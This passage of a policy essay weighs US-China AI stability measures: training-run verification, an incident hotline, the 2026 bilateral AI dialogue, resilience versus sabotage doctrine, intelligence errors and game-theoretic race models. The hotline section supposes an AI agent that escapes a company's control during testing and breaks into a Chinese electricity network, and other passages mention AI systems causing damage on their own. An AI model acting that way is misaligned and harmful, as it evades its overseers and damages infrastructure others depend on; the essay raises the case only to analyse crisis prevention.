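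A limit on training runs avoids part of this problem because it applies to every large run, whatever its purpose. Nuclear inspectors similarly measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, so they do not have to judge its intentions. Large clusters of chips are also easier to see than software, and monitors that return only a yes or a no would reveal less than an ordinary inspection. This reply works best for very large runs. If the threshold has to fall every year, more hospitals, banks and military bases come under inspection, and AI moves back towards the dead zone.

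Daley adds that progress on one of these problems can worsen another. Better AI tools help inspectors spot cheating in a set of records, but also help them infer things the records were not meant to reveal. Opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand more access. Vaynman and Volpe's argument therefore seems strong against a treaty on what AI may be used for, and weaker against a deal to declare a few enormous projects. It is uncertain how long such projects will remain the ones that matter.

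### Confidence-building without limits

Confidence-building measures are meant to prevent misunderstandings without limiting what either side builds. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before test-firing long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Each could check the other's notices against its own radar and satellite data.

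An AI hotline could help in a similar way. If an American company lost control of an AI agent during a test and the agent broke into a Chinese electricity company's network, Beijing might take this for the start of a cyberattack. A quick call with technical details that Chinese engineers could confirm would make that mistake less likely. The channel could also help to settle false alarms about a rival's progress. But a hotline only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A hotline also does little about preventive motives, because a government that correctly understands its rival's plans may still fear them.

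### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun with lighter measures of this kind. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

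Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel's scope is also somewhat unclear. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". A channel covering all AI might be used to report ordinary software failures, while one limited to superintelligence in the sense used by Hendrycks and colleagues might never be used.

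Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help each side interpret the other's results, but it would not show whether a company had run the tests or reported them honestly.

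Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence would be good, but added, "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also warned during the visit that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

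The Chinese accounts do not mention guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in general. A longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. Neither account describes a session of the new AI dialogue, which was set for November. So far, "minimum guardrails" is a phrase from one leader's interview, and there is no text against which anyone could check compliance.

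The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, AsiaOne reported. This would go further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit contain only Xi's general line about human control. Even if Beijing confirmed the pledge, outsiders could hardly verify it, because a satellite photo of a missile launch can't show whether an officer weighed the order or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

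The incident channel is easier to check, at least in that each side can call and see who answers. Regular test calls and a published list of incidents that must be reported would make it more useful. The two governments could also exchange lists of their largest datacentres, and each could check the other's list against its own satellite images without new hardware. Washington has instead been tightening its controls. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

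## Resilience as an alternative, and the dispute over first-strike incentives

Some researchers at RAND would rather make attacks on AI projects pointless than threaten to carry them out. Michael Mazarr calls his version of this idea "Resilient Equilibrium" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but he thinks the promises could be a starting point for other confidence-building measures. Each country would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that its rival had less reason to fear subjugation.

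The United States would meanwhile try much harder to learn how far other countries' AI had advanced and to identify who was behind attacks. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind and felt driven to desperate measures. Mazarr puts most weight on resilience. He wants to disperse, conceal and duplicate AI infrastructure and defend it against hackers and missiles. He also wants to prepare the rest of society, for example by protecting critical infrastructure and practising how to keep essential services running when some systems fail.

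The wider preparations reflect Mazarr's view that the first serious harms will probably come from terrorists who use AI, for example to make a pathogen, or from AI systems that cause damage on their own. Sabotaging a rival's datacentre would do little about either. A country that can contain an epidemic or restore its power grid is safer whoever or whatever caused the damage.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to the AI-enabled weapons its rivals may build. Their aim is to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whatever course it takes, and to have as many options as possible afterwards, rather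 than to win the race or slow it down.

### The example with resilient targets

In the worked example with an expected loss of 3 from waiting, a state would attack if it thought the chance of a rival's strike was above 25%. Suppose both states now protect their AI projects. The loss from being struck first falls from 10 to 7, because much of the project survives. The loss from striking first rises from 4 to 6, because the attack achieves less and the victim can still hit back.

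| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | −3 | −7 |
| State strikes | −6 | −7 |

Holding back is now worth −3 − 4p and striking is worth −6 − p, so striking is better only if p is above 1, which is impossible. Even a state that was certain of being attacked would gain nothing by striking first. Its rival knows this, so neither state has reason to worry that the other will strike out of fear of being attacked.

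The preventive motive remains even with resilience. Each state would do better to strike if its expected loss from waiting rose above 6, however peaceful its rival's intentions. Without resilience, that threshold would be 4. A state that expected its rival to gain a strategic monopoly would probably put the loss far above either figure.

### Whether AI projects should stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, because they think rivals would see fortifying them as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might resort to outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

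Fortification could provoke a strike. Suppose one state starts to protect its datacentres, and its rival, suspecting a bid for dominance, raises its expected loss from waiting from 3 to 5. The rival would lose 4 by striking before the work is finished, so it strikes, even if it is sure that the other state has no plans to attack. It would lose 6 by striking afterwards, so it would then wait. Resilience could therefore be stabilising once it is in place but dangerous while it is being built.

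Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He argues that guaranteed retaliation kept the peace by making a first strike futile, whereas MAIM rests on a constant threat to strike first.

The two camps disagree about what a datacentre resembles. Mazarr treats it like a missile silo, whose protection guarantees retaliation and so makes war less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues treat its fortification like the missile defences that the ABM Treaty limited, since the AI inside might free its owner from the fear of retaliation. Their warning is serious if superintelligence could do that, but otherwise a well-protected datacentre would be much less threatening.

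It is also unclear how much choice governments have. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that Washington could easily make the American AI industry vulnerable deliberately, because the industry is large, has a lot of duplication and belongs mostly to private companies. Those companies may also refuse to pay for more protection.

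But an attacker does not need to hit everything. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Mueller himself warns that partial defences may be worth little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Some attacks also require so few resources that even a tiny chance of success could make them worth trying.

Concealment is the weakest part of Mazarr's plan. If both countries hid their datacentres, each would know less about the other, and inspectors would have much more trouble checking declarations. The plan also depends on excellent intelligence about a rival that may be hiding its datacentres too. Spare capacity, better network security and dispersal to declared sites don't have this drawback. Mueller thinks that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others, and that being able to trace attacks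 is useful under any strategy. These open measures seem safer than hiding sites or deliberately staying vulnerable, although a nervous rival could still object to them.

### Whether rivals can see progress in time

A state that relies on sabotage has to know when to use it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge this. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage based on this false positive could start an unnecessary conflict. The spies might also miss a powerful new model design, a false negative that would let China reach superintelligence unopposed.

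Arnold thinks both errors are likely because chips and datacentres are unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which it had developed for much less than American companies were spending, partly by using better algorithms. Work spread over many laboratories is also hard to track. A state that feared sabotage could release false information to make itself look further behind, and a rival might mistake spying meant to monitor its progress for attempted theft.

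Officials may struggle to judge even a domestic project. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to assess the technical claims behind a Chinese AI programme's timetable and behind an American company's request for government support.

In Arnold's account, missing a real bid for dominance could be fatal, which may push a frightened government to attack on weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival starts a dangerous project in 5% of years, and that spies notice 90% of such projects but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about 32% of alarms would be real. If overlooking a real project does 100 units of harm and attacking a harmless one does 10, attacking minimizes expected harm whenever an alarm is more than about 9% likely to be real. The government would therefore attack after every alarm, and about two-thirds of its attacks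 would hit harmless projects. If resilience reduced the harm from overlooking a project to 15 units, the threshold would rise to 40% and the government would wait for better evidence.

The rival can make the same calculation. Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which a state expects to be attacked because it looks close to superintelligence, and so attacks first. Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman gave a similar warning in March 2025, in a passage that Mazarr quotes. They expected each side to watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

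*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), citing CNN, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in spring 2026 to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. Biddle's title may overstate the danger, since stopping the ship would not necessarily have started a war. The ship also had nothing to do with AI development. But the United States came close to using force against a nuclear-armed rival's ship because of a false report, and progress in AI is harder to check than a ship's cargo.

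Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such errors are dangerous but blame the AI race itself. They argue that a government unable to see what its rivals are doing may attack too early with or without MAIM, whose escalation ladder and inspections are meant to prevent this.

The strength of this reply depends on a distinction in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper separates the prediction that states will sabotage bids for superintelligence from the recommendation that governments try to make such a standoff more stable and more likely. If the prediction is right, refusing to plan for sabotage won't prevent it, and Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong case. If governments would otherwise have left each other alone, preparing sabotage and announcing red lines could create the danger. Mazarr sees no sign so far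 that Washington or Beijing thinks in these terms. But neither seems to have believed yet that its rival was about to pull decisively ahead, so their restraint is weak evidence about what they would do then.

### Whether superintelligence would arrive suddenly

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery would need testing, and factories would need time to turn it into goods or weapons. On this view, no single moment would give one country power over all others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also expect gaps between the great powers to be too short and uncertain to encourage dramatic action.

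Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion could make a small lead decisive. As support, they quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI. They argue that governments can't stake their security on the hope that the leading companies are wrong.

Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research work has risen rapidly, which makes it hard to assume that AI research will speed up only slowly. The rise is much weaker evidence of how quickly a country could turn better AI into military power. Military progress could be gradual even if research advances suddenly, and Mazarr's argument is stronger when applied to the armed forces than to research.

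By Fearon's logic, a slow shift in power should make preventive war less tempting, because the rising state may be able to offset the shift with modest concessions.

Sarah Kreps, however, argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks faster and more transparent progress could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that the speed of the race already leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Transparency seems the more useful part of Kreps's proposal, since speed alone would leave rivals less time to find out what was happening.

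Every proposal would suffer if advanced AI arrived suddenly, because rivals would have no time for sabotage and nobody could build defences against newly invented weapons. If a recursion took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, there would be time for sabotage, but also for talks and for some of the protection Mazarr wants.

### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

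Fear of a strategic monopoly rests largely on the idea that superintelligence could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would work, both because it could not be tested realistically and because it would be so complex. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. If a rival had 100 weapons and each had an independent 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be 37%. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

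Fearon suggests that a state facing much better missile defences could respond by smuggling small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or hiding weapons in the oceans. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. Fearon also points to North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same logic, an economic boom driven by AI would not let a country overrun a nuclear-armed rival.

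Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried about any one weapon than about a state that could keep developing and deploying new ones faster than everyone else. This is a good reply, because Fearon's countermeasures take time, and he accepts that their success depends on how quickly a government acts. But even a state with that advantage would have to risk its own cities on an untested disarming strike, so Fearon seems to have good reason to doubt that it would confidently plan one. He is more worried about a crisis in which both sides fear a first strike, and even a modest improvement in one side's ability to destroy the other's weapons could make that fear worse.

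Because leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller points out, an attack could still happen even if Fearon is right. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. He therefore advises a country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. Governments have only limited control over such claims, because AI companies have good reasons to talk up their technology to investors.

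Mueller also notes that China's leaders may not feel desperate. They might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to put the technology to better use. In that case they would rather spy on American laboratories than sabotage them.

### What formal models and games add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that choose between developing AGI carefully and rushing. The winner receives A and the loser B. If only one country rushes, the careful one still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either rushes, both pay c, the cost of the extra risk of catastrophe. Rushing is the better choice whatever the other country does when

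(½ − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, so the left side is 20. If c is 10, both countries rush and each ends up with 50, although each would have had 60 if both had been careful. If c is 30, each country does better to match what it expects its rival to do, whether that is rushing or being careful. If both rush, each ends up with 30. In this second case, verification could lead both to be careful by showing each country what the other is doing.

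Abraham and colleagues also have the countries repeat the choice over many rounds until one succeeds. With c at 10 and each country sticking to one choice, care can last only if it earns about 1.1 more per round than rushing alone when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 10 more when the chance is 50%. Cooperation is therefore harder when both sides think AGI is close. The model leaves out attacks, so it helps to explain the fear of falling behind but can't show when that fear would lead to a strike.

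*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the countries' options. In its simplest game, the United States and China each make a single choice. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better with sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or possible pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Root finds more hope in shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI.

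Root's result supports the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other, but not the hope that expecting sabotage will keep the peace. In his equilibrium, the sabotage goes ahead and both countries are worse off. A game with a single simultaneous move is a poor test of deterrence, though, because neither side can respond to what the other has done. Repeated play allows responses, but Root finds that it worsens the competition, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can sustain cooperation. Such results depend heavily on the payoffs researchers choose, and nobody knows the real ones.

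Games with human players have a similar weakness, because the designers decide how powerful the AI becomes and nobody suffers if the game ends in war, but they can still show what people consider doing. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The game's developers reported this in 2024, before Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, so the players evidently thought of attacking without a doctrine of sabotage. This lends some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the danger comes from the race.
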